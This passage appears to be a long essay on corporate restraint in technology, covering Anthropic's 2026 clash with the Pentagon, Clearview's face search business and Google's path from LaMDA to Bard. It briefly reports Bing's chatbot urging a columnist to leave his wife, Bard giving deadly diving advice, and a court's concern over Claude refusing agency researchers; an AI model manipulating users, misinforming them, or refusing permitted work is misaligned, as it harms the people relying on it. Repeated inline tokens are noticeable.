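The first objection could disappear as the technology improves. In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei conceded that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He also said Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), which cites Al Jazeera, American forces reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Opponents of military AI might reasonably find the refusal very narrow, but it still started a serious dispute.

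### How the government and OpenAI responded

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that none of the department's many other vendors had ever raised such concerns. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for firms with ties to foreign adversaries, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

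Amodei replied that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies like the Pentagon that already relied on it. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. More than a hundred corporate customers asked Anthropic what this meant for them, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

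Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. In an internal memo that leaked a few days later, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater". OpenAI disagrees. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in July the company published national security principles, in which it said its Pentagon contracts allow no mass domestic surveillance, no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions.

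The first two limits look almost identical to the ones Anthropic had insisted on. Hegseth had demanded an any-lawful-use clause in every AI contract, so either the department made an exception for OpenAI or the limits forbid little that the law doesn't already forbid. OpenAI's summary of its contracts doesn't show which. If the limits do go beyond the law, Anthropic's refusal may have helped OpenAI get better terms than it would have got otherwise.

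Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting the company, and four technology trade associations filed another, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 people who work at major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage experts from speaking openly about dangerous uses of AI.

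### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
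| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in late November 2026 | A permanent injunction blocks it | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The department had accepted the same two limits for two years and had only praised Claude. Nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, his under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement, which he would hardly have written if officials feared sabotage.

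The appeals court viewed the same facts differently. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that, in the majority's view, Anthropic was excluded because it refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. The majority also thought that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations, even though the company cannot access or change a model once the department has it.

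Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the judges relied partly on Claude's refusal, on one occasion, to answer researchers at a government agency. They accepted that people could die if Claude refused during an operation, whether or not Anthropic meant any harm. Lin had given the episode little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The third appeals judge, Karen Henderson, dissented. At a hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

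The majority is right that a model trained to hold its maker's values may refuse an order at a bad moment. But other companies also train their models to refuse some requests, and the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The same reasoning could therefore exclude OpenAI or Google, which the department has not treated this way.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises its argument that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, with the court still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed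 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request, since it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Michael gave no sign of a compromise. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he told CNBC on 20 November that the suppliers are mostly weapons developers, so a product they are not allowed to use to develop weapons puts the department's supply chain at risk.

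### When the customer is a state

Like any customer, a state that dislikes a developer's scruples can take its money elsewhere, but it has more money to withdraw, and many developers depend on it. A laboratory that gets nearly all its funding from one customer can hardly refuse that customer, however its director feels about a project. When Rodney Brooks became director of MIT's AI Laboratory in the late 1990s, the Department of Defense was providing 95 percent of its research funding. In MIT Technology Review's *Lord of the Robots* (2002), he called this "just too much, from any perspective". By 2002 the share had fallen to about 65 percent, mainly because companies were contributing more.

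Brooks was not against military work. His company iRobot made the PackBot, a robot that soldiers could carry and send into dangerous places. In the same interview, he recalled that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the PackBot went into service sooner than planned, and that there was a general push to deploy robots not quite ready for use. An anxious customer was enough to make iRobot hurry, whether or not it had a close rival.

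A state can also hurt a company far more than an ordinary customer can by leaving. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years. The company feared that the full set of penalties would cut its revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 alone, so the loss from refusing could have been at least ten times the contract's value. Anthropic gave this estimate in a lawsuit, where it had reason to aim high, but even a much smaller loss would have exceeded the value of the contract.

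Anthropic survived comfortably. In November 2026 it raised $81.3 billion in its stock-market debut, which Adevărul calls the most any company has raised in a debut. It had many customers outside government, and Lin had blocked the broadest penalties within a month. A smaller company that depended on defence contractors, or one that lost its first court hearing, might not have lasted long enough to win.

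The appeals court's ruling may also influence companies that have never dealt with the Pentagon directly. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) suggests that the government could now use the law against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with its needs. Contractors have to protect themselves in the meantime because, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out, the government only had to win one of the two cases to create legal risk for everyone who relies on Claude in federal work.

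A cautious executive would conclude from the appeals court's ruling that declining a contract term was enough to bring on a penalty, and from Lin's that Anthropic might have avoided the worst of it by refusing quietly. But a quiet refusal does little to warn the public or encourage engineers at other companies, so the government would have suppressed most of the social pressure even if it let the company keep its limits.

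The state can also usually find another supplier. Palantir took over much of the work on Maven, Ghost sold robot dogs to armed forces, and OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal on the day the government turned against Anthropic. These cases support the replaceability argument, that refusing achieves nothing because someone else would build the technology anyway. But changing suppliers takes time. The Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after its talks with Anthropic collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed by Freedom Bunker. A leading developer's refusal can deprive an army of the best tool for a while, which also gives the army a strong motive to compel the developer.

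### Whether democracies need these systems

Hassabis and Manyika's reason for dropping Google's weapons clause deserves consideration. Authoritarian governments will put AI into weapons whatever American engineers decide, and footage of Chinese soldiers with armed robot dogs suggests they have already begun. A democracy with slower or less accurate weapons might lose a war or fail to deter one. Robots can also keep soldiers out of danger, which is how Brooks explained the demand for them after 2001. If the most careful developers refuse to build weapons, armies will buy from people who worry less about mistakes.

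A separate argument is that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, made this argument in a brief supporting the government, which *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* describes. The think tank also argued that a supplier who can withhold critical technology or attach conditions to it creates a risk even without intending sabotage. As an example, Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of their limits, which no commander would want to do during a missile attack.

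This is a strong argument against letting a supplier intervene during an operation, but a much weaker one against limits both sides know about before they sign, because the department can refuse to buy. Amodei acknowledged that military decisions belong to the department and repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers. Democratic control of the armed forces also does not require a company to lose civilian customers because it turned down a military contract.

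The best argument for refusing to supply AI for autonomous weapons is based on the builders' knowledge of their own system. Anthropic's engineers had trained and tested Claude, and they thought it would make mistakes that could kill the wrong people. If they were right, supplying it for weapons would have harmed both civilians and the soldiers who relied on it, even if a foreign rival was willing to take the same risk. Foreign competition is an even weaker reason to supply AI for domestic surveillance. Mass surveillance of Americans does little to deter a Chinese attack, and it gives officials a new kind of power over the voters who are supposed to hold them to account.

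## Face search: withheld by Google, built by Clearview

A private company can build a surveillance tool without a state's backing. Face search takes a photograph of a stranger and finds other pictures of that person online, usually with a name attached. Google could do this in 2011 and Facebook a few years later, but both decided not to sell it. Clearview AI, a start-up with a tiny fraction of their money, got its first paying police customer in early 2019, nearly eight years after Google said it had withheld the tool.

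### What Google and Facebook withheld

In CNN's *Google making app that would identify people's faces* (2011), Hartmut Neven, who ran Google's work on image recognition, said the company could already connect public photographs on sites like Facebook and Flickr to people's names. Such projects had often stalled because colleagues worried about how privacy advocates would react. Neven understood the fear, and said women in particular imagined a man taking their picture in a bar and finding out where they lived. He also said an established company had to be far more conservative than "a little startup that has nothing to lose". Google disputed the report that it was preparing an app, but didn't deny having the technology. Search Engine Land's *He Said/She Said Between Google & CNN On Face Recognition Story* quotes CNN's reply that it had a recording of the interview.

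Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, confirmed the decision that May. "We actually built that technology and we withheld it," he told a conference, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?* He said that, as far as he knew, it was the only technology Google had built and then decided to stop. Newser's *Google* (2011) reports that earlier in the month he had said that a database of faces would cross "the creepy line" and that another company would cross it.

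Schmidt later told an audience at the University of Minnesota that Google's system had a 50 percent chance of identifying someone from a front-on picture if at least 13 photographs of them were online, the Star Tribune reports. A product that failed half the time would have been hard to sell, so Google may have found it fairly easy to withhold the system on principle.

But Google kept to its decision as the technology improved. On 31 May 2013, a few weeks after American lawmakers had questioned it about privacy, the company refused to approve face-recognition apps for Google Glass, its camera-equipped spectacles, unless it had "strong privacy protections" in place (Chapman, 2013). This annoyed some developers, including Stephen Balaban, who argued in MIT Technology Review's *Google Irks Developers with Ruling on Facial-Recognition Apps* (2013) that any successful wearable computer would eventually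 recognise faces. He then wrote his own face-recognition software, according to The Conversation. Google could not control everything that people ran on the glasses.

Facebook's engineers built a working face recognition prototype. Kashmir Hill, a New York Times reporter who wrote a book about face recognition, watched a video of them testing a smartphone fixed to the brim of a baseball cap. When the wearer turned towards a colleague, the phone called out the colleague's name. Hill says in Fresh Air's *Exposing the secretive company at the forefront of facial recognition technology* that Google and Facebook both thought releasing such a tool would be unethical and possibly illegal, and that Google worried about what a dictator might do with it.

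Google kept using face recognition to group pictures of a user's friends, and Facebook kept using it to suggest whom to tag. Engineers at both companies also built tools to identify strangers, but neither company released its tool.

### How Clearview caught up

Modern face search software turns each photograph of a face into a list of numbers. Engineers train a neural network on many photographs of each person until it produces similar lists for photographs of the same person and different lists for photographs of different people. To search, the software converts the new photograph and looks for the closest lists in its database.

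The companies that withheld face search also published research that helped others build it. Facebook's researchers published a method called DeepFace in 2014, and Google's published FaceNet in 2015. On a standard test of whether two photographs show the same person, DeepFace was right 97.35 percent of the time and FaceNet 99.63 percent. Programmers elsewhere soon wrote free versions of such software. Anyone who wanted to identify strangers then mainly needed a huge collection of photographs of faces with names nearby, and social media users had been posting such photographs for years.

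Clearview's main founder, Hoan Ton-That, was not a specialist in face recognition. Hill says in a talk at UVA Law that Ton-That had made Facebook quizzes, iPhone games and an app called Trump Hair. The idea for the company came out of the 2016 Republican convention, where he and a friend wanted to know which strangers to befriend and which to avoid. An early version helped keep left-wing activists out of a party celebrating Donald Trump's election. The product was close to the one Schmidt had feared, and the founders also offered it to Hungary's government, which had authoritarian leanings. They suggested using it at the border to keep out people linked to the financier George Soros's foundations, which support human rights groups.

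Police turned out to be better customers. A detective in Gainesville, Florida, told Hill he had run a stack of unsolved cases through a free trial and got "hit after hit". Hornyak notes that when Hill exposed the company in January 2020, its database held 3 billion faces and, by Clearview's own count, more than 600 law-enforcement agencies had started using it. A data breach soon afterwards showed that many private companies were on the customer list too, according to an archived copy of Wikipedia's *Clearview AI*.

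The database kept growing. Hill told EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, that it had reached 30 billion faces and that Clearview claimed to add about 75 million images a day. Vlačihová, in *60 miliard tváří*, puts it at 60 billion in 2026. (These are photographs, not people. A search for Hill herself returned about 160.)

Hill calls Clearview's advantage "ethical arbitrage", because the company was willing to release what others had not dared to. This is the lone-builder problem, in which the least reluctant developer decides for everyone. The restraint of a few rich companies kept face search engines off the market while only they could build one, but it mattered much less once a programmer with little experience in the field could do it.

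Clearview also avoided social pressure by staying secret. Its website didn't mention face recognition, and the office address it gave was for a building that didn't exist. When Hill asked police officers to run her photograph, the company received an alert and told the officers not to talk to her. By the time the public learned of the product and could object, hundreds of police agencies had come to like it.

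The earlier scientists also did little to stop it. Hill interviewed many people who had worked on face recognition over the decades and found that each assumed somebody else would deal with the consequences once the technology worked.

### Moratoria, lawsuits and fines

In June 2020, during the protests over the police murder of George Floyd in Minneapolis, three large companies pulled back from selling face recognition to police within four days. IBM said it would no longer offer general-purpose face recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed it, and Congress has not passed one.

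These moratoria had little effect on Clearview, because the three companies sold software that compared a picture with the customer's own collection, such as mugshots, whereas Clearview also supplied the collection. If anything, the moratoria left Clearview with fewer competitors. IBM's withdrawal was also less complete than it sounded, since in 2023 the company won a £54.7 million contract for a British government biometrics system that included face matching.

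The courts did more to limit face recognition. A 2008 Illinois law requires companies to get people's consent before collecting their faceprints, and lets people sue for $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case over its tagging feature. Clearview settled with the American Civil Liberties Union in 2022. It agreed not to sell its database to most private companies in the United States and, for five years, not to sell it to anyone in Illinois, including the police.

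Clearview could not afford to pay a large sum to settle a separate class action. Instead, the settlement, which a judge approved in March 2025, gave the people in its database a claim to 23 percent of the company, worth about $51.75 million at a valuation of $225 million. These people, whose photos Clearview collected without asking, will probably receive more if the company does well.

Neven's remark about start-ups explains why the same law affected the two companies differently. Facebook had a lot of money to lose and had to consider every other product it sold in Illinois, while Clearview had one product and little cash. A penalty large enough to deter Facebook would have bankrupted Clearview, and Clearview's founders could have accepted that risk from the start.

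European regulators imposed larger fines but had less success in collecting them.

| Country | Year | Fine | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million | No known payment |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million | No known payment |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million | Still in court in October 2026 |
| France | 2022–2023 | €25.2 million, including €5.2 million for ignoring the first order | No known payment |
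| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million | No known payment |

The penalties from the four EU countries total €95.7 million, and apparently none of it has been collected. Clearview has no offices or customers in the EU for regulators to act against, and it denies that European law applies to it. Vlačihová describes the case as a test of Europe's privacy enforcement that is not going well. Clearview is still fighting in Britain, where it argues that face search does not monitor anyone's behaviour and that an order to delete its data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

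The companies whose sites Clearview had scraped sent letters telling it to stop and delete the photographs. Hill said in 2023 that none of them had sued. A lawsuit might have failed, since an American appeals court had recently sided with a firm that scraped public LinkedIn profiles. But Facebook and Google, which had refused to identify strangers themselves, did rather little when Clearview used their users' pictures to do it.

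The American government has become an important customer. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI FedRAMP bid could ease federal procurement of facial recognition* reports that immigration officers use Clearview in criminal investigations, and that the company has begun a federal security review that would make it easier for agencies to buy. Clearview has also built an AI tool that starts from a face and compiles possible addresses, employers, aliases and associates, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*. The company says it has never offered the tool to customers and has no plans to release it in its current form.

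### Meta's glasses

Meta, Facebook's parent company, seemed for a while to be moving further away from face recognition. In 2021 it shut down Facebook's tagging system and deleted more than a billion faceprints, as nextpit's *Minority Report in Real Life* reports. It also left face recognition out of its first Ray-Ban smart glasses that year, reportedly for technical and ethical reasons.

After the glasses became popular, Meta planned to add face recognition to them. MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the feature, called Name Tag, could arrive as soon as that year. A wearer could look at someone and ask Meta's AI assistant who they were. Meta was considering whether to identify only people the wearer already knew on a Meta platform or also strangers with public accounts, such as on Instagram. It did not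 intend to make everyone searchable. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly wanted the feature to set the glasses apart from competitors, and Apple was preparing its own pair.

According to an internal memo from May 2025, Meta would launch the feature in a "dynamic political environment" in which many "civil society groups that we would expect to attack us" would be busy with other concerns. Whoever wrote this believed that social pressure was a serious obstacle and proposed waiting until it was weaker. This is only one memo, and other people at Meta may have had moral objections that it doesn't mention. But if the company's own unease had kept the feature out of the glasses, it would not have mattered whether its critics were busy.

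Meta replied publicly that it was still thinking through its options and that "some products already exist in the market", a mild form of the replaceability argument. Such products did exist. In 2024 two Harvard students had connected Meta's glasses to PimEyes, a face search site open to the public, and identified strangers on the Boston subway. Clearview and PimEyes had made Meta's restraint look less useful, which made it easier to abandon.

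EFF (2026) warned that the feature could lead to billions of dollars in legal battles. This was plausible, since Meta had agreed in 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion over its earlier use of face recognition. In June 2026 Wired found unreleased Name Tag code in the app that accompanies the glasses. Meta had added core components as early as January, although the feature did not appear to be switched on (Horne, 2026, *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*). The app was on 50 million phones (Constantin, 2026, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*). Meta removed the code within days.

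EFF's Quintin and Alajaji (2026), in *VICTORY*, credit the public outcry. They are probably right, because little else had changed in those few days. Still, a company loses very little by deleting code that nobody was using, and Meta can put it back. In July the Financial Times reported that Meta was also developing "super sensing" glasses that would record sound continuously and take a photograph every few seconds. Biometric Update's *AI glasses reveal widening gap between Meta’s privacy safeguards and AI ambitions* adds that executives had considered letting the glasses do this without turning on the light that warns bystanders. In October two senators asked Meta for details of its safety testing by 26 November, according to Engadget's *Senators are looking into 'serious privacy risks' with Meta's AI glasses* (2026).

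### What the delay was worth

Someone could reasonably defend Google by saying that nearly eight years without commercial face search was a benefit, even though the technology came anyway. During that time, most people could attend a protest or visit a clinic with little risk that a stranger with a phone would learn their name.

The software also became more accurate, particularly for people with darker skin, after researchers showed how often it failed on them. It still makes mistakes. Randal Reid, a Black man from Georgia, spent about a week in jail over thefts in Louisiana, a state he had never visited, because Clearview had matched him to a man on a shop's camera. An earlier and cruder version would probably have produced more such arrests. (Large databases make this harder to avoid. If software confused two strangers only once in a million comparisons, a search of 3 billion photographs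 would still turn up about 3,000 wrong faces.)

The delay could also have given lawmakers time to act. Hill points out that the United States once restricted secret recordings of conversations, which is why most surveillance cameras there still record no sound. But Congress did not pass a comparable law for faces. The EU banned the indiscriminate scraping of photographs to build face databases, but only from February 2025, about six years after Clearview's first sale. Illinois had already passed the most useful law three years before Schmidt's announcement.

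The years of waiting also did harm, because people went on posting photographs under their own names, many of them assuming that nobody could search for a face, and every picture made Clearview's eventual database better. If Google had released a limited, opt-in version in 2011, it might have alerted people to the danger while there were far fewer pictures to scrape. But I think the release would more likely have made face search normal, because Google's audience was so large.

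The restraint probably did more to limit who could use face search than to delay it. Clearview mostly serves governments, partly because of the lawsuits, and no large company has yet put the ability to identify any stranger into an ordinary phone. Allyn reports in *Why Silicon Valley hasn't released face search engines* that most people who follow the industry think one eventually will. Anyone determined enough can already identify a stranger. A PimEyes subscription costs about $30 a month, and one user told Hill he had searched for naked pictures of the women on his Facebook friends list. Neven had described almost exactly this kind of man in 2011, when Google had the best face search system and would not sell it.

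## Google's chatbot before and after ChatGPT

By 2021 Google had built two capable chatbots but kept both from the public, partly for the same reasons it had withheld face search. It responded to ChatGPT within ten weeks, though it had never released a face search engine to compete with Clearview. Clearview sold to the police and took no business from Google, whereas ChatGPT looked as if it might replace the search engine that brought in most of Google's money.

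### Meena and LaMDA

In January 2020, Google described Meena, a chatbot that could chat about almost anything. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) explains that the researchers trained it on 40 billion words of social media conversations and asked paid raters whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Specificity matters because a dull chatbot can easily make sense. When the researchers wrote a simple program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok", raters found 70 percent of its replies sensible and none of them specific.

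The final score was the average of the two percentages. Meena scored 79 percent and people scored 86. MIT Technology Review reports a score of 56 percent for Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won the field's best-known prize four years in a row.

Raters were supposed to mark factual errors as not making sense, but they were not asked whether a reply was harmful. Google's announcement, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020), said the company was not releasing even a research demonstration because of difficulties with safety and bias. It added that Google might share the model in the coming months to help other researchers.

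The team renamed the project LaMDA and enlarged the model from Meena's 2.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to as many as 137 billion. In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played two recorded conversations in which LaMDA answered questions as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. The research paper, *LaMDA* (2022), reports that a larger model talked better but improved less on safety and factual accuracy. The researchers made more progress on safety and accuracy when they filtered out harmful replies and let the model consult a search system and a calculator.

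Two of the builders, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted to release the chatbot anyway. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, they asked Google to let outside researchers use it, tried to get it into the Google Assistant, and later asked for a public demonstration. Executives repeatedly turned them down. Pichai asked them to stay but wouldn't promise a release, and in late 2021 they left to found Character, a start-up whose chatbots play figures such as Socrates.

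The Maven protesters had pushed Google to be more careful, but here engineers whom it badly wanted to keep were pushing it to be less careful. Shazeer had helped invent the Transformer, the type of model behind both LaMDA and ChatGPT.

### Safety, reputation and search revenue

Google had three reasons to wait, but only one of them, safety, counts as reluctance. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, said Google's leaders rejected a limited release of Meena because it did not meet the safety and fairness standards in the AI principles the company adopted after the Maven protest. The LaMDA results make this reason credible, because the researchers had measured the safety problem and only partly solved it.

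Google's concern for its reputation is better described as a response to social pressure it expected. About a week after ChatGPT took off, staff asked at a company meeting whether Google was losing its lead to less cautious start-ups. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* reports that Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, replied that a chatbot's mistakes could make people trust Google's other products less. They had reason to worry, since Microsoft had withdrawn a chatbot called Tay in 2016 after users got it to express support for Hitler.

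A chatbot also threatened Google's revenue, a reason to hold back that had nothing to do with unease. Grant and Metz report that digital advertising brought in more than 80 percent of Google's revenue. A search page earns money when people click on advertisements, and someone who has read a complete answer has less reason to click. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and was by then running a rival start-up, thought this was the real explanation. "It's not that they were cautious," he says in *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, arguing that Google was unwilling to undermine its existing business.

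He probably overstates his case. Google also refused to allow a demonstration for a few researchers, even though that would have cost it no advertising revenue. His explanation better explains Google's reluctance to put a chatbot into search itself.

Reputation seems to have mattered more by 2022. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had become convinced that LaMDA was sentient, says the company considered releasing a version of the model that May but dropped the idea when his claims caused controversy internally. Google says his concerns had no merit, and it fired him after he published his conversations with the model. In August it let the public try LaMDA, but only in a few structured scenarios inside an app called AI Test Kitchen.

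ChatGPT changed two of Google's three reasons for waiting. A rival's chatbot could now take clicks away from Google's advertisements whether or not Google released its own, so protecting search revenue became a reason to move quickly. Google's reputation could also suffer if it looked slow. The third reason, safety, changed little between November and December 2022.

### From ChatGPT to Bard

| Date | Event |
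|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2022 | Google's management declares a "code red" |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces its own chatbot, Bard, and opens it to testers |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft presents a version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot from OpenAI's technology |
| 8 February 2023 | Alphabet, Google's parent company, loses about 9 percent of its market value after a Bard error |
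| 21 March 2023 | Google opens Bard to some of the public |

Google's entire agenda changed in nine days, according to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023). Pichai, who had defended caution to his staff that same month, ordered a set of AI products to be ready immediately. Kent Walker, the company's top lawyer, had to win over the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of executives who were supposed to weigh the risks. Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution* describes a recording in which Jen Gennai, who ran Google's Responsible Innovation group, recalled that Walker told the executives AI was the company's priority, asked for their concerns and then said, "Let's get in line."

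Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, returned for meetings about how to respond to ChatGPT. The company planned to show more than 20 new products in 2023, and Deccan Herald reports that its safety standards varied by product. For a chatbot in search, it prioritized accuracy and safety. For other products, it would try to limit hateful, dangerous and false output but did not expect to prevent it. Google also set up a fast-track review called the "Green Lane" and planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept, according to Khaleej Times.

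Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI and openly wanted to take on Google. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, called Google the "800-pound gorilla" of search and hoped it would respond. "I want people to know that we made them dance," he said (Fortune, 2023). He told TechCentral that it was the first day of a new race. A month later, the Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote to colleagues that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term, even though its head start is sometimes only a matter of weeks. He thought it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry now about things that could be fixed later.

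Google's haste showed almost at once. In a promotional example, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had taken that picture years earlier. Tercek, in *The AI Arms Race intensifies the bizarre dynamics*, reports that Alphabet then lost about $100 billion in value in one day, while Microsoft's shares rose 3 percent. Microsoft's demonstration had also contained factual errors.

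### What staff said about Bard

Google asked employees to test Bard before releasing it to the public. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation carried by Insurance Journal, draws on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. One tester called Bard "a pathological liar" and another called it "cringe-worthy". A third said it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a fourth said its answers on scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee wrote, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people saw the message, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

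At a company-wide meeting, someone asked why Google would start with search when these models were so poor at facts. Jack Krawczyk, Bard's product lead, replied that "Bard is not search" but a creative companion, though he admitted that Google couldn't stop people from using it like search (Fortune, 2023). A user who asked Bard about diving could therefore still get a wrong answer.

In March two members of Gennai's team assessed Bard in a formal review and recommended blocking its release. People familiar with the process told the New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. She disputes this, saying that she corrected mistaken assumptions, added more risks to the list and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

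Gennai's defence still leaves the reviewers with very little power. She told the newspaper that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. If so, Google could take that decision away from its safety reviewers by calling a product an experiment.

Gennai had also told her group in December that Google might have to compromise to release products faster. Products still needed a perfect score on child safety, but 80 or 85 percent might be enough on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias. Some employees thought that the checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots, which may have been true. Others told Bloomberg that managers had instructed ethics staff not to get in the way or try to kill any of the new products.

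The Maven protest had worked partly because Google feared losing its engineers. By early 2023 the company was cutting about 12,000 jobs, including those of at least three people on the responsible AI team, one of them the team's head of governance. A worried reviewer could no longer assume that Google would mind if they resigned.

### Bing's troubling conversations

About ten months before Bard's release, ethicists and other employees at Microsoft also warned in internal documents that the technology behind their company's planned chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Microsoft released the chatbot anyway, and within days some users reported aggressive or creepy replies. In one long conversation, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

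This behaviour was emergent, and nobody at Microsoft had chosen it. It became a fairly public test of whether developers would stop when their machine was unsettling. Microsoft called Bing a work in progress and quickly made changes, including a limit on chat length. It had taken Tay offline in 2016, but it kept Bing running. Tay's output was arguably worse, and shortening Bing's chats was an easy partial fix, but Microsoft also had far more to lose by withdrawing in 2023.

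Some people at Google had long believed that new technology should reach the public early because feedback improves it faster. Bing gives this view some support, since outsiders found the problem and Microsoft responded within the month. Early release is a reasonable way to deal with a chatbot that declares its love to a journalist, but a poor way to deal with mistakes the company can't reverse, such as bad diving advice that could kill a user.

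In mid-March Microsoft laid off the remaining members of Ethics and Society, once one of its largest technology ethics teams. Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, said hundreds of other employees still worked on ethics.

### Competition or a forgiving public

Google might have released Bard even without a threat to its business, because ChatGPT had shown that people would tolerate errors. ChatGPT made false statements, yet it had an estimated 100 million monthly users by spring 2023. Google had held back partly because it feared the public's reaction, and ChatGPT's popularity was evidence that Google had been too pessimistic. Employees told Bloomberg that the company's leaders thought the public might forgive the shortcomings of products called "experiments". Google said it wanted to give Bard to testers, "even if it wasn't perfect", because of all the excitement.

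Learning that its customers were forgiving explains why Google thought it could release a chatbot, but not why it rushed. It could still have spent another six months on the safety work. Instead, it announced Bard the day before Microsoft's event and shortened its reviews. One of its AI teams was told in an internal memo to prioritise a response to ChatGPT, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2023). Meta was under similar pressure, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reports that employees there circulated memos urging faster approval of AI products.

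The fall in Alphabet's shares also counts against the idea that tolerance was the main cause. One wrong answer about a telescope had cost Alphabet roughly $100 billion in market value, which gave Google good reason to doubt that people would forgive it as easily as they forgave OpenAI. Yet it opened Bard to the public six weeks later. Investors are not the public, and they may have cared less about the error than about the impression that Google had fallen behind, but in that case the fall was itself a form of competitive pressure.

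Competition therefore probably explains most of Google's speed and its decision to release the chatbot over the reviewers' objections. Public tolerance better explains why Google released it as a separate product, with disclaimers and the label "experiment". Google would probably have released a chatbot eventually, since it was already letting people try LaMDA in 2022, but without ChatGPT it would have had more time to improve the model first.

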